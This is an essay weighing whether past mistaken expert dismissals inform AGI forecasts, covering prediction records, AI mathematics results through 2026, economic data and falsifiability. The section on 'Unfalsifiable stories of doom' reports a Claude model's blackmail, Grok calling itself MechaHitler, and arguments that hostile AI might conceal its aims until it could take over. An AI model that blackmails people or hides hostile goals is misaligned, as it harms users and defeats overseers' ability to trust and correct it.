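Enthusiasts have made many predictions that did not come true on time. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor judged mostly false. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, which Taylor judged false in the sense that matters. One popular account on X expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another expected AI to score 75 percent on a very hard exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2 percent.

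Taylor warns that this sample is biased. Striking predictions about the next year tend to come from people who expect dramatic change, so a collection of them will make enthusiasts look less accurate than they are. Lists of failed dismissals have the same selection problem, but they make skeptics look less accurate. Taylor also marked one of her own skeptical predictions false. She had expected models to keep failing some form of a word puzzle.

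Some of the enthusiasts' boldest predictions have deadlines only weeks away. In 2025, David Patterson said there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, defining AGI as AI that can do all jobs. His prediction was as confident as any dismissal of flying machines, and it looks certain to fail.

A steadier source is the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. The report acknowledges that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits, since its writers award these themselves. It also explains that a higher score wouldn't necessarily be better, because most of its predictions are about unusual events. Someone could score well by predicting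 that nothing unusual would happen, but those predictions would tell readers nothing.

Their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend over a billion dollars training a single model within a year. They marked that prediction wrong, but it happened later. Through the 2024 edition, they did best on products and company behavior, at 75 percent with half credit, and worst on investment and geopolitics, at 38 percent, though each of those last two groups had only four predictions.

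### Mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of the skeptics, because they made dated claims and a proof is either right or wrong. On 5 April 2025, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus published *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, which warned that models' scores on mathematics tests could be misleading if the problems had been in their training data. In their conclusion, they complained that models claimed to have solved problems when they hadn't, and said they had seen no evidence that any instruction could get a model to say "I give up". Their judgement was mostly about existing models and may well have been fair at the time, but AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad less than four months later.

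The medal didn't impress many mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge as a student with his own olympiad gold and being unable to help any research mathematician there. His comparison was a reasonable description of the gap between contests and research, but a human career turned out to be a misleading guide to how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

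In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce, on its own and at a cost comparable to a human expert's, papers as good as the best few of 2025. He offered odds of three to one, which makes sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25 percent chance. In an interview with Epoch AI after the 2025 olympiad, he said that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or medium olympiad question, and that models hadn't really succeeded on problems that required creativity.

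By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet, according to his statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He wrote that he had misjudged the models that already existed, let alone the ones about to come. He thought his explicit claims had been cautious and the mistake was more in their tone.

Progress then became much faster. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. OpenAI counts 63 percent as full solutions and 27 percent as solutions of special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired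 fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Mathematicians' reactions show how little they expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one result, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

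Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with internal Claude models to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). He posted four pages of text and, on the same day, 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Simon's 1957 forecast of an important new theorem had now indisputably come true, more than half a century late.

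These results refute some skeptical claims but not others. Anyone who said in 2025 that language models could handle only contest problems, or that research mathematics was many years away, was wrong by a wide margin. The Next Web's headline *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* doesn't fit the October results, only 21 percent of which were counterexamples.

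The same article describes a more careful doubt from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist. Gowers thinks that models have little reason to learn which lines of attack to abandon, because they are fast enough to try everything and the literature rarely records dead ends. His doubt is easy to respect because he has said he will drop it when a model produces a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had considered trying. He also expects models to keep improving.

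Enthusiasts mostly did better on mathematics, though they were not always right. In 2024 Aidan McLau, then a commentator on AI, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and each carries a million-dollar prize. Taylor marked the prediction false. Less than eleven months after the deadline, a different company's model solved one while working with a mathematician. Someone who had believed McLau would still have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who had believed Litt.

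Even people who expected rapid progress were surprised. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would write a paper that year good enough to publish in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science outlet. By August it judged that this had happened in spirit, although critics doubted that a model could explain its results well enough to write the whole paper.

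### Impressive on tests, slower in the economy

Many people who follow this record suspect that enthusiasts are right about what AI can do and skeptics are right about how much difference it makes. Epoch AI quotes a version of this view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict. A fair amount of evidence supports this view.

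The Planned Obsolescence forecasts covered ten AI tasks, giving five an 80 percent chance of success by the end of 2026 and five a 20 percent chance. By August, progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecasts, as several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's olympiad. But the blogger was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for twenty guests, one of the 80 percent tasks, and was certain it couldn't yet organise a wedding. The blogger points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so a list of them will make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work.

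Economic data from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that people and firms are adopting AI quickly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The economists judge its effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but a productivity measure that excludes gains from using existing staff and equipment more intensively grew by just 0.07 percent.

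In November, Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the accompanying stock market boom. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, based the estimate on a model that the Federal Reserve uses. His figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not the effect of using it. He sees the beginnings of a productivity gain from its use, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

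Enthusiasts' predictions about jobs have done badly too. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, gives the example of radiologists in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese article on whether AI has really raised productivity. He says people expected AI to make radiologists useless, but hospitals want more of them because AI lets each one read far more scans.

Revenue doesn't fit the pattern. The AI Digest forecasters were more bullish than almost anyone, yet the leading companies' sales were nearly twice the forecasters' median prediction. Zitron's predictions were largely about money, and according to Luu he got those wrong as well. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble, though he said valuations might rise further before falling. In November 2026, Furman was still describing a boom.

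Skeptics have been right about AI's effect on national productivity and on most jobs, but wrong about whether customers would pay for it. Both can be true because AI companies are still small relative to the whole economy, and because firms can buy a tool long before they reorganise their work around it.

The 2022 tournament suggests that this pattern extends beyond AI. Its participants were too pessimistic about what software would do and too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which require people to build expensive plants. Similarly, Albright's panel found that the 1967 forecasts about computing and communication did far better than the rest.

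It is hard to say how long skeptics will stay right about the economy. The Federal Reserve economists did most of their work by June 2026, before the largest mathematical results. Even those results may not affect the economy much for a while. In an October update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 results, although he was sure that some would follow once people understood the new ideas. The evidence so far neither refutes nor confirms the view that transforming the economy will take decades.

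### Should an old error count against the next claim?

A forecaster's past errors should usually change how you read their next forecast, but less than people tend to think. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the olympiad. Suppose that beforehand you thought their AI forecasts were equally likely to be accurate or much too low, and that if they were too low, events they gave 2.3 percent would happen 20 percent of the time. You would then have read their 2.3 percent as about 11 percent. After the gold medal, you should be about 90 percent sure that their forecasts are too low and read their next 2.3 percent as about 18 percent, which is much higher but still means the event probably won't happen.

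Correcting a forecast also requires knowing which way the forecaster errs. If a skeptic always expects AI progress to take twice as long as it does, you can learn a lot by halving the skeptic's estimates. Forecasts that err in both directions are harder to use, even if their average error is smaller.

How much a past error counts against someone depends on what the error was about. Litt's mistake about research mathematics should make people less willing to accept his next doubt about what models can prove. It has little bearing on his claim, also made in the interview, that AI-written nonsense is making it harder for journals to review papers. Similarly, Musk's missed date for superhuman AI is a reason to discount his next date, but barely a reason to doubt that such AI is possible.

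Luu adds that the reasons behind a prediction deserve as much attention as its result, because someone with Zitron's record could have reasoned sensibly and someone who was right every time could have been lucky. It also helps to look at how people respond to being wrong. Litt publicly explained how he had been wrong. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whom Russell answered in 2014, has been scoring his own date-specific predictions for years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a section on developments that surprised him and that he had failed to predict eight years earlier.

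Judging whole groups is riskier. In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, were paying too much attention to AI risk. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* (2026), he said he had been obviously wrong. He now thinks that when people who take AGI seriously predict something wild, he should engage skeptically with the argument rather than dismiss it. Some of them expect the economy to grow by 30 percent a year, but he still doesn't.

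That seems about right as a response to this group's record on AI capabilities, but it would be a mistake to judge people's accuracy by their camp. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late dates for human-level AI did about equally well, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy was unrelated to how much risk people saw. Marcus and Zitron would both call themselves critics of the AI industry, but the fact that one of them was wrong about Google is very little evidence about the other's next prediction.

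## Could any evidence count against the argument?

Someone who corrects for experts' past errors can easily correct in only one direction. Suppose a person treats one researcher's prediction of AGI within ten years as evidence that it is near, but answers another's doubts by pointing out that Rutherford had doubts too. Then no expert opinion can lower that person's estimate. This is the charge that the argument from past dismissals is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it.

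People rarely make both moves so openly. Dafoe and Russell came close in 2016, but they cited worried researchers only to rebut Etzioni's claim that experts weren't worried. That doesn't commit them to trusting experts only when they are worried. The charge fits Clarke's First Law better. Under that law, a distinguished elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong, so the thing is probably possible whatever the scientist says.

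### Why expected evidence must balance

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, because they believed witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as further proof. An observer at one trial would have heard only one argument from each pair, but Spee had seen enough cases to know both.

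Yudkowsky opens *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) with Spee's account, to introduce a rule of probability that forbids this kind of reasoning. Statisticians know the rule as the law of total expectation. Your probability now must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each result is:

> probability now = (chance of a dismissal × probability after a dismissal) + (chance of an endorsement × probability after an endorsement)

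If one result would raise your estimate, the other must lower it, and the less likely result must move you further.

Suppose you give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and you are about to ask a panel of experts. You think there is a 70 percent chance they will dismiss the idea and a 30 percent chance they will endorse it. Your current estimate should equal the average of the estimates you would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If a dismissal would raise your estimate to 25 percent, it contributes 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 points to that average. The other 2.5 points must come from the endorsement, so an endorsement would have to lower your estimate to 2.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 8 percent.

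| How you treat the experts | After a dismissal | After an endorsement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You ignore them | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| You trust them somewhat | 15% | 31.7% | 20% |
| You take a dismissal as a good sign | 25% | 8.3% | 20% |
| You take both as good signs | 25% | 30% | 26.5% |

The reasoning in the last row breaks the rule. A person who reasons this way gives an estimate of 20 percent but expects to end up at 26.5 percent on average, so their estimate should already be 26.5 percent. Once they correct it, a dismissal that leaves them at 25 percent lowers their estimate slightly, which means they are treating dismissals as weak evidence against AGI.

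Yudkowsky has written that you can sometimes foresee that almost any specific fact about a subject would move your opinion in the same direction. The 2022 post *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* reconciles this with the rule, because if you can foresee the move, you should make it now. One reader gave the example of planning a project. Any particular setback would lengthen your estimate, and you expect some setback, so you should allow more time before you know which one.

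The rule also limits Clarke's law. Suppose an idea has a 99 percent chance of being possible if the scientist calls it possible ("almost certainly right"), and a 90 percent chance if the scientist calls it impossible ("very probably wrong"). Then your estimate before the scientist speaks must lie between 90 and 99 percent, so the two halves of the law can't both hold for an idea that starts out looking unlikely.

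The rule restricts only what you can expect to happen. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a statistics blog, gives an example of two rival models, each starting at 50 percent. The first model's probability rises to 60 percent on average if that model is true, and falls to 40 percent on average if the second is true. So a person whose estimate has gone up for years may simply have been right, though they should be able to say what would have brought it down.

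### Which versions pass

The possibility version passes easily because it is only the claim that a dismissal doesn't reduce the estimate to zero. Under this version, a dismissal is never a reason to raise the estimate.

The uninformative-expert version, which corresponds to the first row of the table, passes as long as the person who holds it also ignores experts who agree with them. They can't dismiss a skeptical professor and then quote the head of an AI company who thinks AGI is close.

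A looser form of the argument lets its proponents count endorsements from insiders at the leading project as evidence, since Yudkowsky thinks only those insiders can see a breakthrough coming. Their word could be strong evidence even if an outsider's dismissal is almost none. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is close, and hearing insiders say so would raise your estimate to 80 percent. If you expected a 5 percent chance of hearing this, not hearing it should lower your estimate only to about 17 percent. If you expected a 20 percent chance, not hearing it should lower your estimate to 5 percent. So you can treat an endorsement as strong evidence and its absence as very weak evidence only if you expect endorsements to be rare.

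The skeptics-are-wrong version usually fails this test. Someone who treats a dismissal as evidence for a technology has to treat an endorsement as evidence against it, and people who post lists of failed dismissals don't usually lower their estimate of AGI's chances when a famous scientist says it is coming. They could instead start from a high estimate on other grounds, but then their confidence comes mainly from those grounds, as the calculation for a single dismissal showed.

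Evidence could count against the precautionary version because expert dismissals can lower its estimate of the risk. A dismissal might lower the estimate from 20 percent to 15, which could still be too high to ignore. An opponent can refute this version by showing that dismissals are reliable enough to bring the risk below the level that justifies preparing. But its defenders have to name that level in advance, or they can always say that the remaining risk is high enough to justify preparing.

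### What would show that experts can tell near from far?

The uninformative-expert version passes the balance rule, but it could still be false. It is a claim about history, and a researcher could test it by taking a fair sample of technologies and recording what experts said fifty, twenty, ten and two years before each one arrived. If the share who said "decades away" fell steadily, experts can tell near from far, at least roughly. If it hardly moved until the last year or two, Yudkowsky is right.

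But finding an accurate forecaster afterwards can't refute him, because he allows that somebody in the crowd may have said "decades" when the technology was decades away and "five years" when it was five, but thinks nobody would have known to listen to them. A critic would have to pick the forecaster beforehand, based on their record, and then wait to see whether they were right.

Some of the evidence Yudkowsky cites is about AI itself. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 percent chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and they gave the same chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers were giving estimates they had no way to make. A milder explanation is that the second group had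 first answered questions about particular occupations, and may have given a later final date to stay consistent with those answers. Even so, an estimate that shifts by 77 years depending on the questioning can't be very informative.

The Riemann proof of November 2026 is a more recent case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before the news whether a proof would take AI several more years, and answering that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. Both stories are what you would expect under the uninformative-expert version. But people are retelling them because the proof was a surprise, and if 2035 was the forecasters'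 median, they may have given 2026 a reasonable chance.

### The two-year challenge

Yudkowsky's question to the panel of researchers works better as a test, because the panelists had to commit to an answer before anyone knew the outcome. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. Asking for the least impressive feat keeps people from choosing something absurdly hard to be safe. After a silence, two panelists answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no method would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems scored 50 to 60 percent at the time, and within months one reached about 70.

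A skeptic who names a feat that AI won't achieve can be proved wrong, but the same predictions can also test Yudkowsky's view. If skeptics named many modest feats and were right about nearly all of them, they would have shown that they can tell what is out of AI's reach. Two years may be too short to refute him, since he accepts that people can sometimes predict that far ahead, but the same success over five or ten years would be a serious problem for his view. Someone who expects AGI soon should likewise name a feat that AI will have achieved in two years if they are right.

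In August 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4, readers of the forum LessWrong predicted what the model wouldn't be able to do. In *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, one person was 95 percent sure that it couldn't contribute to the core cognitive tasks of AI programming. Another was 90 percent sure that it couldn't play an unfamiliar board game as well as an average human beginner. A third proposed asking it how a change to the pawn's first move would affect chess strategy. Somebody then gave a reworded version of that question to the older GPT-3 and got an answer that seemed good enough, so AI may have been able to do this before GPT-4 came out. The programming forecast is harder to score because its author didn't say which tasks were "core".

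*gpt-4 prediction*, an essay by a skeptic, explains why even a well-informed person can be bad at predicting what the next model will be able to do. The order in which models gain abilities has little to do with how hard the tasks seem to people. GPT-3 had to be larger to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well between many languages, and neither it nor the first ChatGPT could handle Morse code. The skeptic was tempted to name Morse code as a safe bet for something the next model would also fail at. Losing that bet would have shown very little about AGI, so a fair challenge needs to score many tasks together. But if experts can't tell which tasks are hard for machines, their feeling that AGI is very hard is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

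### The dispute over *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

The most prominent charge of unfalsifiability in the AI debate is about danger rather than dates, and it does not involve Rutherford. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by current methods will develop aims alien to ours and, once they are more powerful than we are, will kill everyone in pursuit of those aims.

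Barnett and colleagues want a theory of murderous superintelligence to predict something about earlier systems, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly behavior is weak evidence about its aims because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object most to this argument. They reply that one could equally discount the kindness of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the cookies are consistent with a plot to poison everyone. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

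The cookie example would be a good answer to someone who inferred malice from kindness. But it relies on long experience of colleagues who bring food and don't poison anyone, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more powerful than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence". The balance rule allows this, provided they give that friendliness some weight.

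Barnett and colleagues also weaken their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable by offering evidence against it. They think the theory would most naturally predict that users would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, but millions of people use AI every day and rarely do. Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behavior that they say fits the theory, including blackmail by a Claude model and the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices and so support the opposite view. If any of this counts against the theory, then the theory is falsifiable and at worst badly supported.

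Their stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares say, after each surprise, that their views had always allowed for it. That would make their way of arguing irrefutable, but evidence can still refute a hypothesis that is defended this way. A claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2035" will be proved false if AGI hasn't arrived by then, however often its defenders mention Rutherford. Showing that a claim's defenders argue badly removes one reason to believe it, but isn't a reason to think it false.

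S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay line by line, argues that no existing model could take over or survive without humans, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the absence of plots is almost no evidence that models aren't hostile. S.K. also cites several chatbots' strange preoccupation with spirals as an example of an alien drive. This second point does more to make the theory testable, because researchers might trace the spirals to something ordinary in human writing.

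Commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that logical arguments are evidence too, and that some dangerous behavior shouldn't appear until systems are much more capable. Two of them tried to arrange a bet. Because a pessimist couldn't use winnings paid after a catastrophe, they discussed a bet in which the pessimist receives $1,000 now and, if the world is still normal at the end of 2034, repays $2,000 adjusted for stock market growth. They hadn't settled the terms, but a bet like this would at least make the pessimist lose money for being wrong.

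Other defenders of the pessimists say that a prediction is testable only relative to a rival prediction. For example, someone might predict that a fire in a room will spread and kill the dog inside. She makes many testable predictions against a person who expects the fire to go out. But if the other person agrees that the fire will spread and thinks the dog will survive, their predictions differ only about the end. On this view, the pessimists made testable claims against everyone who said that AGI wasn't coming, and they began to look unfalsifiable only when their opponents accepted that it was.

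This is correct to a point. If two theories give the same probability to everything we will see in the next few years, that evidence can't favor either one. Critics answer that evidence can still refute some claims more easily than their opposites. Another day without Jesus's return doesn't refute the claim that he will return, but his return tomorrow would refute the claim that he never will. The same is true of claims about what AI can do. One reader of the first blog post by Yudkowsky's institute, from 2007, found in it the claim that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof in 2026 confirmed this claim, but no earlier failure could have refuted it.

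Even if two rival views are equally untestable for now, the people who hold them can't claim any level of confidence they like. Each side has only theoretical arguments and a starting estimate, and someone who is 99 percent sure of extinction needs far better arguments than someone who says 10 percent. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky. Defenders of the pessimists reply that you can be sure a chess program will beat you without knowing any of its moves. People can be sure of that because such programs have already won so many games, but superintelligence has no such record yet. Under the balance rule, pessimists who became more confident as they watched language models improve must also accept that some other course of events would have made them less confident.

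### Skeptics who change the test

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* imagines taking systems that can chat about science and write a serviceable will back to the 1990s. People then would have been alarmed, but the article's author still feels that something is missing. Skeptics who respond to every success by naming a new missing ability can become as hard to refute as people who answer every doubt by citing Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic energy.

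A skeptic who treats AI's inability to do some task as evidence that AGI is far off has to treat later success at that task as evidence that it is nearer. For example, a skeptic might give AGI a 20 percent chance of being near, and think AI would have a 60 percent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by some date if AGI were near and a 20 percent chance if it weren't. If the date passes without a proof, their estimate should fall to 11 percent. If AI finds the proof by then, their estimate should rise to 43 percent, rather than stay at 20 while they move on to the next missing ability.

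Dropping a test after a machine passes it can still be reasonable. Yudkowsky argues that the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most misjudged. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned more about chess than about how close AGI was. But a skeptic who has misjudged ten tasks in a row should start to doubt their choice of an eleventh as a test.

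The researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, show how to change a test openly. Models scored around 5 percent on the first when it came out, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent in late 2024. Models approached human scores on the second about a year after its release in early 2025. On the third, released in March 2026, GPT-5.5 initially scored 0.43 percent. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, defends the series as a progressive research programme, which seems fair because each test has clear scores and can be beaten in public. But a low score on the newest test is weak evidence that AGI is far away, given how quickly scores rose on the second.

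After the Riemann proof, some critics redefined "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and argue that the AI proofs offer none of this. Philosophers had similar worries about the computer proof of the four-color theorem in the 1970s, so the idea isn't just an excuse. But anyone who forecast that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis meant "prove" in the ordinary sense, and was wrong.

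Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and adds that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because Alpöge guided the work for months. He is right that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived, but the proof can still make it more likely that AGI is near. He also thinks current AI could not have done it alone, a claim somebody can refute by getting a current system to solve a comparable problem without such help.

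Six weeks earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus had written that OpenAI's October results might be a real step toward AGI or might have no use outside mathematics. He listed what OpenAI had not disclosed, including the system's design, its training and how often it failed. The list would have been more useful if he had also said which answers would change his mind.

Enthusiasts can change the test too, by making it easier. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Marcus et al., February 2026) argues that people who say AGI is already here have redefined the term, which used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

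The simplest way to make the dispute testable is to set a date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* does this in its title. If AGI exists by then, under a definition fixed beforehand, the prediction will have been wrong, even if AI still can't do some things. If it doesn't, people who expected AGI by then will have to lower their estimates, and citing Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic energy won't answer the failed forecast.

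## Does the argument apply equally to confident warnings about AI?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous can also cite past mistakes, in their case false alarms about new technology. In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing because he thought it would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen argued the same year that humans have feared their own inventions since the myth of Prometheus, although fire became the foundation of civilization. On this view, today's warnings about AI are probably mistaken too.

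The argument from past mistaken alarms is the argument from past dismissals in reverse, and the two share evidence. Socrates's criticism of writing, cited as a mistaken alarm, also appears in Ruben Hassid's list of failed dismissals, which Hassid uses to argue that AI will succeed. If Rutherford's mistake counts against people who say AGI won't come, mistaken alarms should count in the same way against people who say it will kill us.

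The usual objection to LeCun and Andreessen is survivorship bias, because their examples are all technologies that turned out to be safe enough to keep. Nobody puts hydrogen passenger airships or poisonous pesticides on such a list, because the people who warned against them were right. The list therefore shows only that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe, and you can't apply that to AI without first knowing that AI will turn out to be safe.

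The fears on the list are also about much smaller harms than the fear that AI will end the human race. Some Victorian doctors, for example, thought that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers mad.

### Coffee, halibut and Rutherford

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay after seeing someone argue that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee, and coffee is fine. He more often hears the same argument made with overpopulation or global cooling as the example. He always replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks how anyone knows that AI isn't one of those. He is baffled that intelligent people seem surprised by this reply.

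Alexander looks for a better argument behind the inference from past false alarms to AI. People may mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but global cooling isn't a technology. They might instead mean that the world never ends, but people who feared overpopulation expected mass deaths rather than the end of the world, and the Black Death and the Second World War did kill on a huge scale. Neither principle explains why a false alarm about coffee should tell us anything about AI. Alexander compares the reasoning to hearing that somebody wrongly denied that halibut are fish and concluding that AI must be a fish too.

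Alexander then asks whether he ever reasons this way himself, and finds that he does. He had thought Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard was a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it has the same form as the coffee argument, because it goes from a mistake about one technology to a possible mistake about another. Alexander shares Russell's worry about AI, so he is criticizing an argument that supports his own side.

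He tries several repairs, each of which would save both arguments or neither. One is to treat the example as a lesson in humility. He doesn't think we can learn even that from a single case, since someone who doubts he will win the lottery needn't reconsider because somebody once won. At most, the example refutes people who claim absolute certainty, and he thinks few people do. The lottery comparison seems too harsh. We can work out the odds of a lottery from its rules, so another winner gives us no reason to revise them. We have no such rules for working out how often physicists are wrong, and someone who had never thought about it might well have underestimated it.

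Another way to repair the argument is to treat an example such as Rutherford or coffee as a reminder of the many failed predictions the listener already knows about. But everybody also knows of cases on the other side. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, and the experts who rejected perpetual motion were right. So Alexander says that anyone who wants to use the reminder must first establish which kind of error is more common. He concedes that enforcing this rule would eliminate most public argument.

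His demand is reasonable, but meeting it wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that counting failed dismissals wasn't. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 technologies are catastrophic, and that experts warn about all 10 and about 90 of the 990 safe ones. Nine out of ten warnings are then false. Yet a warning raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 10 percent, so anyone who ignored warnings because most of them are false would miss useful evidence.

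In his last attempt, Alexander compares the coffee story to ordinary evidence, such as the claim that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks are some evidence if the speaker noticed them while surveying both armies, but almost none if the speaker was looking for points in Russia's favor, because some such point would exist whichever side was ahead. We know the coffee and Rutherford stories from people who were looking for such examples.

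Even the coffee example is doubtful. The people who feared coffee included kings and queens, who thought coffee houses bred revolution, and Alexander notes that organizing in coffee houses did contribute to the English revolution of 1688 and the French Revolution. Their fear of coffee, like Rutherford's remark, looks less mistaken once you know the worry behind it.

Each version of the argument from past dismissals has a counterpart for warnings about AI. The modest one is that an alarm doesn't prove a danger, which is true. Others could be that experts sound alarms about equally often whether or not a technology is dangerous, or that people who warn about AI are probably wrong. The precautionary counterpart is that alarms are too unreliable to justify giving up an enormous benefit. This is close to Andreessen's real position, and it depends on the size of the benefit at least as much as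 on anyone's record.

The economist David Friedman applies the argument to both confident dismissals and confident warnings. Writing in Cato Unbound in 2018, he answered the law professor Ryan Calo, who had said that AI was somewhere between a century and infinity away from matching all of human cognition. Friedman's main example against Calo is a failed warning. In the 1960s nearly every expert thought population growth was leading to catastrophe, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Instead, extreme poverty fell and people in poor countries ate more. Friedman concludes that a confident prediction a century ahead about AI, population or climate is "worth very nearly nothing".

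Friedman at least applies the same standard to everyone, but his example doesn't quite fit his conclusion. Ehrlich predicted famines within about ten years, and Friedman himself makes a forecast over a similar period when he agrees with Calo that human-level AI is unlikely in the next decade or two. If anything, Ehrlich's example shows that a confident expert consensus can be wrong even about the near future.

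### How often are warnings false?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects many warnings that people should have heeded. In 1956 Japanese officials identified a disease among people who ate fish from Minamata Bay and traced it to waste from a chemical factory, but the factory kept using the process that released mercury until 1968. Experiments had shown by 1961 that the pesticide DBCP shrank rodents' testicles. Farmers kept using it, and in 1977 men at a plant that made it began to worry that they couldn't father children. Public-health scientists objected to leaded petrol as early as 1925, but drivers used it for most of the century. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that secondhand smoke is harmful.

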